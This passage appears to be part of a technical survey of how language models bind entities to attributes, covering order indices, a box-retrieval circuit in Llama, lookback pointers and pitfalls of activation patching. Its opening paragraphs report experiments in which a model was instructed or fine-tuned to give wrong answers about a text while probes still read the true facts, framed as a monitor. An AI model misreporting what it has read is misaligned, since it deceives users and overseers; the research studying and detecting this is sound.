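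In the lower half of the table, the facts that the probes read from the vectors are much more accurate than the model's own answers. The instruction to answer the opposite came before the text, so it could have affected how the model paired people with countries, but it evidently didn't. In the last row, Feng and colleagues had trained the model to give wrong answers whenever the text was in Spanish. Its answers then contained no correct facts, but the probes still recovered most of the facts in the text. These are mild tests of a model that misreports what it has read, since in one case the model was openly told to give wrong answers and in the other it was fine-tuned only on its answers to questions.

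A third test used texts that stated the gender of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations, sometimes against the stereotype. The model's answers were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype. The probes showed the same bias, but much less. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect the model twice, once when it binds a gender to an occupation and again when it answers. A monitor that reads the bindings would avoid only the second effect.

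The probes identify the relation "lives in" indirectly, from the fact that the attribute is a country. This works only if each person is linked to only one country, and it would fail for someone who was born in Peru and lives in Italy.

### Order of mention

In the hypothesis, *k* is only a label for the pair. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, investigated what this label consists of, using texts that place seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. Each prompt ended with a phrase like "Box Z contains the", and they collected the vectors at the box's letter in that phrase. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the boxes were arranged along one direction in the order the text mentioned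 them, regardless of their letters.

Editing the vector along this direction changed the model's answer. For a box that contained the coffee, adding one step made the model answer "stone", and adding two made it answer "map". With more steps, the answer moved further down the list, although the model sometimes repeated or skipped an object. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within a range or jump over one. They found the same kind of direction in Llama-3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

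In two tests by Dai and colleagues, the direction tracked the order of the boxes rather than their token positions, which also increase from one box to the next. The first test put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the text, which shifts every position but leaves the order unchanged. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. The second test padded texts with repeated statements so that boxes with different places in the order stood at the same token position. Their values along the direction still followed the order.

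The same direction encodes the order of items even when the text doesn't bind them to each other. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that objects and boxes appeared one after another with no relation between them, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The values for objects and boxes in the same position still correlated strongly, only slightly less than before.

These vectors come from the prompt's final phrase, while Feng and Steinhardt edited vectors in the original statements. The two results are consistent if the model copies the order index from the statement to the question, but Dai and colleagues didn't trace that step.

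### A grid of entities and relations

One index per pair isn't enough when an entity has several attributes of the same kind. In one text, Mexico manufactures a boot, Jordan designed it, Turkey imports it and India bans it. The text then names four more countries for a radio and four for a chair. All the boot's countries would have the same tag, so the tag couldn't show which of them bans it.

The same three researchers studied such texts in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), using a thousand short narratives in each of five subject areas. They numbered the entities and the relations in the order the text introduces them, so Jordan has entity index 1 and relation index 2. They predicted both indices from the vector at each attribute in a middle layer, using partial least squares. This form of regression finds a few directions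 in the vectors that are related to the values to be predicted.

In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. Plotted along the first two directions, the attributes form a rough grid, with one axis for the entity and one for the relation. Dai and colleagues call this a cell-based binding representation.

To check whether the models use the grid, they asked questions that don't name the relation. One text states that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question then gives "Sean to Perm" as an example and asks for the corresponding city for Jose. To answer "Berlin", the model needs the relation index from Perm and the entity index from Jose. Dai and colleagues then made three kinds of edit:

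- They moved an attribute's vector across the grid in the original text. The attribute's score was highest in the cell for the entity and relation in the question and fell gradually as the vector moved away from it.
- They shifted the relation index at the example, the entity index at the name in the question, or either index at the last token. Each time, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose.
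- They distorted the vectors within the grid's subspace, which lowered accuracy considerably. Distorting them in a random subspace had little or no effect.

Dai and colleagues avoided direct questions, such as where Jose is now living, because a model could answer them by finding the same phrase in the text. The results therefore show that the models can use the grid when the wording doesn't help, but not how much they rely on it when the wording does help.

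The grid isn't the same in every subject area. A regression fitted to texts about countries predicted the indices in other areas with uneven accuracy. Its predictions improved after Dai and colleagues shifted the vectors by the average difference between countries and the other area. They take this as evidence of a common structure, but the improvement is not very surprising, since they calculated a separate shift for each cell.

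The entity index also identifies the right person in texts that contradict gender stereotypes. In the set-up that Feng and colleagues had used, predicting the entity from the vector at the gender word was 95% accurate for stereotypical texts and 94% accurate for anti-stereotypical ones, whereas the earlier probes still showed some bias.

### Is an order index a disguised position?

A tag can encode order and still be consistent with position independence, which concerns how the model uses a tag after creating it. Feng and Steinhardt moved vectors that the model had already computed. If the vector for "Bob" already contains the information "second person", moving it in front of Alice's doesn't change what it contains. Their test shows that the model doesn't match names to countries by where the vectors are when it answers, but position may still have played a part in creating the tags.

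The filler experiments go further because they change the positions before the model computes anything. They rule out a simple count of tokens, but not a count of entities. In the two-person texts, an abstract tag for "the pair with Bob in it" always coincides with an index for "second", so distinguishing them requires texts in which the attributes come in a different order from their entities.

Feng and colleagues used such texts, introducing two people and then referring to them as "the former" and "the latter", in either order. In the binding subspace, the vectors grouped by the person they referred to, not by the order of the references. Dai and colleagues (2026) also used such texts, reordering the attributes of the second and third entities or leaving some out. A regression fitted to the altered texts predicted the indices in the original ones fairly well, and vice versa (R² around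 0.8, where 1 is perfect). The relation index therefore reflects the order in which the text first introduced the relations more than it reflects local word order.

The index thus works like an abstract tag in that an attribute can receive the index of its entity even if the attribute's own position in the text suggests a different one. Meaning also influences the index. In the grid, attributes of relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", lie closer together than attributes of dissimilar ones, whereas a pure count would keep them equally far apart.

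But the index isn't completely independent of surface order. The propositional probes worked just as well when long phrases separated a name from its country, and they still worked after most changes of order, but they failed when the statements were nested. The model's own answers also became less reliable when the information came in an unusual order. Feng and colleagues suggest that the probes are sensitive to order because the model is.

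The index also differs from a computer's memory address because neighbouring indices have similar vectors in these models. Memory addresses can be arbitrary, and neighbouring ones are no easier to confuse than distant ones. Dai and colleagues could fit the regression almost as well with the values 1, 5, 30 and 100 as with 1, 2, 3 and 4, which suggests that the vectors encode the items' order rather than exact numbers.

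Order indices seem to be widespread. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes them as a common finding in language models, and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) mentions their discovery in the much larger Llama-3-70B, where they link characters, objects and the objects' contents. Models can also retrieve a bound item by using the words themselves or a direct reference.

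### Two entities at one token

Under the binding ID hypothesis, each token carries one word and one tag, which is not enough for some sentences. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the word "food" must be bound both to Alice, who prepares it, and to Bob, who consumes it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, followed this sentence with "Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other large models had trouble with such questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them.

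The models that perform poorly still have information about two entities at one token. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as "brave" or "calm" that the description implied but didn't state. From the vectors at the ends of sentences, a probe could read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. The two traits were encoded in largely separate directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

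The model uses the two slots for different purposes. The prior-entity slot helps it determine who came after Alice in a list, or whether two neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. The model uses only the current-entity slot to answer which character is tall, even though the same fact can be read from the other slot. This may explain the errors with "food". Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that newer models either make better use of the second slot or get around its limits in some other way.

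### Binding in vision transformers

The experiments on text don't explain how a model determines which words should get the same tag. There is a partial answer for vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and keep one vector for each. For these models, the binding problem is to represent which patches belong to the same object.

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained probes on seven such models to predict whether two patches show the same object. The probe computes *xWy*ᵀ + *b* from the patch vectors *x* and *y*, the same kind of comparison that the matrix *H* makes between the tags of a name and a country. Each image contained two blobs of identical shape, colour and texture, so the probe couldn't rely on appearance alone.

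To test whether the models use continuous outlines, Tartaglini and Lepori broke them up by rotating individual patches or rearranging the patches within each object. The probes were regularly more accurate on whole blobs than on scrambled ones, but they still did far better than chance on the scrambled images. Continuity is therefore only one of the cues, alongside others such as the distance between patches.

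Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They moved one patch on a blob's edge out of line and measured how much its neighbours attended to it. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended most strongly when the edge was unbroken. Heads that responded to continuity in blobs also tended to do so in line drawings and in objects from photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66.

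For each probe, they disabled the five most sensitive heads in the layers before the one it reads. In many of the models, this reduced the probe's accuracy more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones, so these heads help create the binding information. The experiment doesn't show that the models use that information, because it measured the probe's accuracy and not the models' performance on a task.

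## How the model finds the bound item: circuits and pointers

Matching tags on "Bob" and "Thailand" store the pair. To answer a question about Bob, attention heads must use the name in the question to find the country in the text, then copy the country to the end of the prompt. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced a circuit that does this in Llama-7B in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*.

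### A circuit for seven boxes

Their prompts list seven boxes with one object each and then ask about one of them:

The spoon is in Box R, the candle is in Box H, the magnet is in Box Z, … Box Z contains the

The objects stay in their boxes, so the model only needs the original pairing of object and box. Because the statements mention the object before the box and the question mentions the box first, the model can't answer by finding the same phrase earlier in the text and copying the next word. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with the 14% expected from guessing among the seven objects.

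Prakash and colleagues found the relevant heads by path patching, working backwards from the answer as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 small. At each step they replaced heads' signals with those from a prompt about other boxes and objects, and kept the heads for which this most reduced the probability of the right object. They then removed heads that contributed little, leaving 72 of the initial 90. These fall into four groups, which the table lists in the order information flows through them.

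| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "Z" in the statement | Collect information from the statement |
| Position detectors | 20 | "Z" in the question | Use that information to represent where the object is |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | Bring the object's position to the end of the prompt |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | Attend to "magnet" and copy it |

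The first three groups form a chain in which each group reads the previous one's output. The last link differs in that the position transmitters' output enters the value fetchers' queries, so it determines where those heads attend rather than what they copy.

The circuit sends only a position from "magnet" to the "Z" in the statement, then to the "Z" in the question, and finally to the last token. The object's name stays at its own token until the last step, although the model has already processed "magnet" when it reaches the first "Z" and could copy the word along the same route. Consistent with this, when Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to earlier ones, they found that the early layers needed access to the "Z" in the question and the later layers needed access to the object.

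To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they replaced the output of each attention head outside it with that head's average output and left the feed-forward layers intact. With only the circuit's 72 heads intact, the model was still right 66% of the time. With ten random sets of the same number of heads at the same tokens, it was almost never right.

Llama must also have heads outside this circuit that can do some of the same work, possibly backup heads like those in GPT-2 small. Without the value fetchers, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, but the complete model without those heads was still right 19% of the time. Without the position transmitters, the circuit was right 2% of the time and the complete model 23%.

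### What the heads carry

Prakash and colleagues tested what information a group carries by designing pairs of prompts for which each possibility predicts a different answer. For example, one prompt places a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The other places a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. The researchers copied a group's output from the second run into the first. If the group carries the object, the model should answer "computer". If it carries the object's position, the model should answer "cross", because the cross is third in the first prompt, as the computer is in the second. They used another pair of prompts to test in a similar way for the box's label.

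All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and five of the seven position transmitters carried its position. This position resembles the order index that Dai and colleagues found. It doesn't seem to be a count of tokens, because filler at the start of the text interfered with the patch much less than mentions of additional boxes did.

The structure readers responded to none of these tests. They mostly attend to tokens in their own statement, and Prakash and colleagues named them for this pattern. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy only from 66% to 58%, and what they contribute remains unclear.

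### What fine-tuning changes

Prakash and colleagues ran the circuit from Llama-7B, without adjusting it, in several versions of the model that they or other developers had fine-tuned. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations with users, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat was trained with a method that adds small trainable matrices to the model, and FLoat without it. Prakash and colleagues define "faithfulness" as the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's accuracy. This differs from the faithfulness of a linear relational embedding.

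| Model | Whole model | Llama's circuit alone | Circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Training Llama on arithmetic made it considerably better at a task about boxes, and most of the improved performance still depends on the original heads. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search for circuits in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, in the same four groups with the same roles as Llama's. They describe these larger circuits as approximately containing Llama's, but the overlap is looser than that suggests, because 13 of Llama's 40 value fetchers are missing from the corresponding group in both models.

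To find out which part had improved, they introduced cross-model patching. They gave Llama and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and copied the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Llama matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy when given the value fetchers' output, and improved substantially when given the position transmitters' output. These gains also suggest that fine-tuning kept the encoding similar enough for Llama's later layers to use the copied vectors.

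The value fetchers come last in the chain, so their output also reflects any improvement earlier in the circuit. The result for them therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning improved those heads in particular. The result for the position transmitters is better evidence of where the gain comes from, because Llama's own value fetchers find the object more reliably when they receive a better position signal.

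### Pointers, addresses and payloads

A signal that tells later heads where to attend works like a pointer in a computer program. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general version of this, which they call a lookback. It has three steps:

1. The model creates a reference to something in the text, such as "the second character".
2. Attention copies this reference to two places. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds information the model may need later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model needs that information.
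3. A head at the later token turns the pointer into a query, which matches the key computed from the address. The head then attends to the earlier token and retrieves the payload.

The pointer and the address needn't be identical vectors, as long as the head's query and key matrices make them match.

This arrangement suits a model that processes the story before the question. The model can store addresses next to the facts and create a pointer once the question arrives, instead of working out every possible answer in advance.

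### A story about two characters

Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied lookbacks with short stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked the same about the bottle, because she didn't fill it and nothing in the story lets her see Bob fill it.

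They propose that the model answers the question about the cup by using two lookbacks in a row. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink. The model has an order index for each.

| Lookback | Pointer at the last token | Address at "coffee" | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Indices of Carla and the cup | Indices of Carla and the cup | Index of the drink |
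| Answer | Index of the drink | Index of the drink | The word "coffee" |

The binding lookback thus retrieves only "second drink", and the answer lookback turns this into a word.

The experiments tested each part in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered about 95% of such questions correctly. Every test used 80 pairs of prompts, with only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

The clearest test concerns the answer lookback. In another story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the last token from this run into the original one. When the vector came from layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contains the word itself. When it came from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt.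 The pointer account predicts this because the copied vector refers to the first drink, which is beer in the original story. If the vector had already contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea".

To test the addresses, researchers swapped the story's two sentences and copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from the swapped version onto the same words in the original. This changed only the words' indices, yet the model now gave the other drink. The effect was strongest at layers 33 to 38.

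In a third experiment, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. They swapped the indices at the names and containers in the story, and the answer mostly stayed the same. This is expected if the swap changes both the address and the pointer, so that the two still match. When they also froze the vectors at the drinks, so that only the pointer could change, the model switched to the other drink. This combined intervention worked between layers 20 and 34.

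Prakash and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. But with only two characters, a wrong pointer can lead only to the other drink, so these tests can't distinguish an index for "second" from a signal for "the other one". They therefore repeated the tests in the Qwen model with three characters, objects and drinks, and again found both lookbacks.

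They also found signs of the mechanism in BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories. The pointer for the answer lookback appeared in nearly the same layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct (33 to 51), but in different directions of the vector. The model can therefore encode the same kind of pointer differently in different texts, so directions found with one set of stories may not work on another.

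### When one character can see the other

A longer version of the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob now believes the cup contains coffee, while Carla still has no belief about the bottle. The model has to combine the sentence about who can see whom with the earlier sentence about the coffee.

Prakash and colleagues (2025) propose a third lookback for this, in which the model creates a reference at the sentence about visibility, keeps one copy there as an address and sends another to the question tokens as a pointer. To test this, they used pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could see the other's actions. They copied vectors from the version with visibility into the version without it and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

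| Vectors copied | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Sentences about visibility | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing either set of vectors alone was not enough, but replacing both was. We would expect this if one set held the address and the other held the pointer, since replacing only one would create a mismatch. But an ordinary transfer of information from one sentence to the next could produce a similar result if it happened gradually over those layers, so the evidence for this lookback is weaker than for the answer lookback.

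It is also unclear what the payload contains. Prakash and colleagues (2025) speculate, based on results from blocking attention between the sentences, that it may be the order index of the character being observed. A test with three characters might have helped, but none of the three models could solve that version reliably.

Many smaller models have trouble even with two characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% of the questions correctly without the sentences about visibility and 31% with them. The lookbacks therefore describe how some capable models solve the task, and we can't assume that models that fail at it use the same method less accurately.

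### Heads that attend to the right word

Researchers could skip much of this work if attention patterns were enough to identify a circuit. They could find the heads that attend from the end of the question to the right answer and assume that these heads produce it. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested this assumption in three models that use about a billion parameters per token.

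Each prompt gives the cities where two people live and then repeats one of the names, as in "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Bob lives in". For each model, Xu selected the five heads with the most suitable attention pattern and replaced their outputs with averages. For comparison, he did the same with heads that mainly attend to the previous token and with random heads in the same layers as the selected five. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

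| Model | Accuracy before | Five selected heads | Previous-token heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | +37 | −6 | −8 |
| OLMo 1B | 79% | −27 | −32 | +6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91% | −9 | −38 | about −6 |

In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to do the binding raised accuracy to 86%, and each of them also lowered accuracy on its own. They attended to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one, and four of them mainly attended to the first token of the text, as many heads do regardless of its content. When Xu excluded heads of this type and selected five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points.

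The same exclusion would have been a mistake in OLMo, where all five selected heads mainly attend to the first token but three of them help with the task. Xu concludes that researchers should remove heads one at a time instead of relying on any rule about attention patterns.

Pythia is a weak example because it barely solves the task, and Xu acknowledges that it provides the only clear case of harmful heads. The prompts also allow a shortcut that the box task was designed to prevent. A model can find "Bob lives in" earlier in the text and copy the next word, and previous-token heads typically help with such copying. Removing heads that specialise in continuing repeated phrases lowered OLMo's score by 18 points and Pythia's by 14, which suggests that these models use the shortcut. It lowered OLMoE's score by only about 6 points, no more than removing random heads did.

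Xu's results are a reason to be cautious about the name "structure readers", which is based on an attention pattern. They don't undermine the box circuit as a whole, because Prakash and colleagues (2024) chose its heads by their effect on the answer.

### Patches that create their own effect

Interventions can mislead as well, particularly when they change only one direction in a vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers and combines them into an output:

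hidden = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

Only *h*₃ passes the input on to the output. The number *h*₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output (it is disconnected), while *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero (it is dormant).

Running the network on 1 and on 5 gives (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching only the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This exactly matches the second run's output because the patch uses the difference in *h*₁ to switch on *h*₂, which the network never uses otherwise. The result makes it look as if the patched direction carried the input.

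Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as the one about John giving Mary a drink. They trained one direction in a feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream just after it, each to encode which of the two names comes first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

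| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The effect in the feed-forward layer depends mostly on a part of the direction that normally can't influence the output, and it disappears when the whole vector is patched. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The residual stream is less vulnerable because every component adds its output there, so information at that token can't bypass the patch.

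In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the test would also reject good explanations. In the tiny network, even *h*₃ has a disconnected part by this definition, and removing it lowers the output of the patch from 5 to 1.8.

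That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Scaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The tiny network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

The reply's criticism of the experiments is stronger. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a patch to one of them can matter without changing the answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may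 only produce one particular answer, and that it should be tested on facts it wasn't trained on.

The two groups agree on where the information is. Wu and colleagues' own patches changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the feed-forward layer. Patching any single attention head in the relevant layer did not change the answer, but patching the combined output of the layer's heads did in 48% of cases. Testing heads one at a time can therefore miss information that several heads carry together.

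The lookback experiments avoid the most obvious version of this problem. They patched the residual stream, and in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching whole vectors gave similar results to patching selected directions.

A patched vector may also be unlike any the model produces itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves, for simple cases, that swapping individual entries between vectors will eventually produce such vectors. A software library, *reward-lens* (2026), flags patched vectors that lie far from the usual range and treats them as suspect if they also have a sizeable effect on the output. A real mechanism could fail this check too, so a flag is a reason to examine the result more closely but doesn't refute it.

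Even a patch that works as predicted is evidence for an algorithm only over alternatives that predict a different result. For example, the answer "beer" rules out the possibility that the last token already contained the word "tea", but it doesn't show whether the pointer encodes a place in the order of mention or some other feature the first drinks in the two stories share. Researchers usually measure how often the model and the proposed algorithm give the same answer after the same intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that they do this on a sample of inputs and that the number of possible algorithms is vast.

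## What the pointer contains: position, word or direct reference

Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. A pointer at the end of the question could lead to "tea" in several ways, depending on what it contains. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three:

- Positional retrieval uses the order index. The model works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the food in the fourth group.
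- Lexical retrieval uses the word in the question. The model looks for the food whose vector contains the information "Tim".
- Reflexive retrieval uses a direct reference to the answer's own token. The pointer already singles out "tea", and attention only has to fetch it.

The experiments on the box circuit and lookbacks had suggested that the pointer contains the order index. But they used lists of two, three or seven groups, and the evidence was weakest for the longest lists.

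### When the answer comes first

Reflexive retrieval seems roundabout, because the model must identify the answer before it can refer to it. Models use it because attention can only read earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain "Tim", so lexical retrieval can find "tea" by searching for "Tim". But it can't find who loves tea by searching for "tea", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and so can't be contained in the vector at "Tim".

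The model can solve this in three steps. First, it stores a reference to "Tim" at the token "tea" in the statement. Then, at "tea" in the question, attention finds the earlier "tea" and copies the reference. Finally, the last token receives the reference and uses it to attend to "Tim". Positional retrieval would also work here, since both words have the index "fourth", so the model needs the reference only where the order index isn't reliable enough.

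Gur-Arieh and colleagues found evidence for this route in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They blocked attention from the word in the question to the same word in the statement and to the token after it. When the answer came first in its group, this lowered accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, the model was still right 90% of the time even with attention blocked from the question word to every entity in the text. This makes sense if a lexical pointer comes from the question word itself, while the model has to get a reflexive one from the text.

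### Two texts with four possible answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts to find out which kind of pointer a model uses. After patching, each kind would lead to a different answer.

| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
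| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the last token's vector from the run on the second text into the run on the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. At that layer, the vector should contain a pointer but not yet a food.

A positional pointer from the second text means "the second group", which contains jam in the first text. A lexical pointer means "the food that goes with Ann", which is ale in the first text. A reflexive pointer refers to pie, which is in Pete's group. If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

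The word "pie" is in the second group of one text and the third group of the other. If a reflexive pointer leads to "pie" in both texts, it must identify the word rather than its position.

### A reference or the answer itself

Another possible explanation for the answer "pie" is that the copied vector already contains that answer, in which case there would be no pointer left to follow.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer didn't appear in the first, for example by making Ann love cod. If the vector contains the answer, the model should output "cod". If it contains a reference, attention will find no match for "cod" in the first text. The model relied on the order index instead of outputting the new word, and often selected a group near the one the index indicated.

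When the patch was repeated one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer with the missing word, so it doesn't simply avoid answers that the text doesn't mention. Consistent with this, blocking attention to the answer's token stopped reflexive retrieval at the earlier layer but made no difference at the later one. Together these tests are good evidence that the vector first contains a reference and then, one layer later, the word.

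### Lists of up to 20 groups

The main experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and two of the models did all ten tasks. The lists had 3 to 20 groups.

The results were similar across models and tasks. When the copied order index pointed to the first or last group, the model nearly always followed it. In the middle of a list of 20, the index explained only about 20% of the answers. There the model relied more on lexical and reflexive pointers, depending on where the answer stood within its group. It used mostly reflexive pointers if the answer came first, mostly lexical ones if it came last, and both if it came in the middle of a group of three.

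The 20% figure understates the influence of position because it counts only exact hits. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the one the index indicated. So the index is still present in the middle of the list, but it is imprecise. Consistent with this, probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the model's vectors but confused the middle ones with each other.

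Longer lists also make longer texts, so the blurring could come from the number of groups or the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists to the length of a list of 20, the results still depended mainly on the number of groups. This helps explain why experiments with two or three characters found clean positional retrieval, since nearly every group in such a short list is first or last.

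In ordinary text, the three pointers all lead to the same word. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the order index agree with the stronger of the other two pointers for that type of question, the model consistently gave the answer they shared. A blurred index can thus narrow the search to part of the list, while the word or the reference picks out the exact group.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three pointers into a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

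score(*i*) = *w*ₚN(*i*) + *w*ₗ (if *i* = *l*) + *w*ᵣ (if *i* = *r*)

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. N(*i*) is the height at *i* of a bell curve centred on *p*, so the positional term also raises the scores of groups near *p*. The curve's width, σ, varies with *p* and is largest when *p* is near the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of a single group, with a weight that can vary with that group's place in the list. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

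In the patched example, *p* = 2, *l* = 1 and *r* = 3. Let the weights be *w*ₚ = 5, *w*ₗ = 1.5 and *w*ᵣ = 0.5 (invented numbers), and let σ be 1:

| Answer | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Score | Probability | Probability if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1.21 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.71 | 51% | 12% |
| jam | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 25% | 82% |
| pie | 1.21 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.71 | 19% | 4% |
| tea | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 4% | 2% |

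When the curve is wide, the order index gives jam only slightly more weight than its neighbours, so the lexical pointer is enough to make "ale" the most likely answer. The order index alone determines the answer when the curve is narrow. The formula describes the difference between the middle of a list and its ends in the same way.

To fit the real weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r* in lists of 20 groups. For each combination, they patched 150 pairs of texts and averaged the model's probabilities. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and kept the rest for validation and testing. The next table shows how closely the formula matched Gemma 2's probabilities on the music task, where 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no overlap.

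| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional pointer only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional pointer only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
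| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for an exact order index and 0.50 for a uniform guess. The exact index does worse than the guess because it puts all the probability on one group, often the wrong one. A blurred index without the other two pointers scores between 0.69 and 0.84. Much of the full formula's gain over the exact index therefore comes from the blurring. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were similar.

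The fit is for averages over many texts, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also leaves out some interactions. For instance, the lexical pointer had a stronger effect when it pointed to a group near the one indicated by the order index, and a weaker effect when it pointed to a group near the reflexive pointer's target.

### Filler text and long inputs

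Real texts rarely list facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences that mention no entities, such as "this is a known fact", and put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups. They tested the small Gemma 2 model this way on the boxes task.

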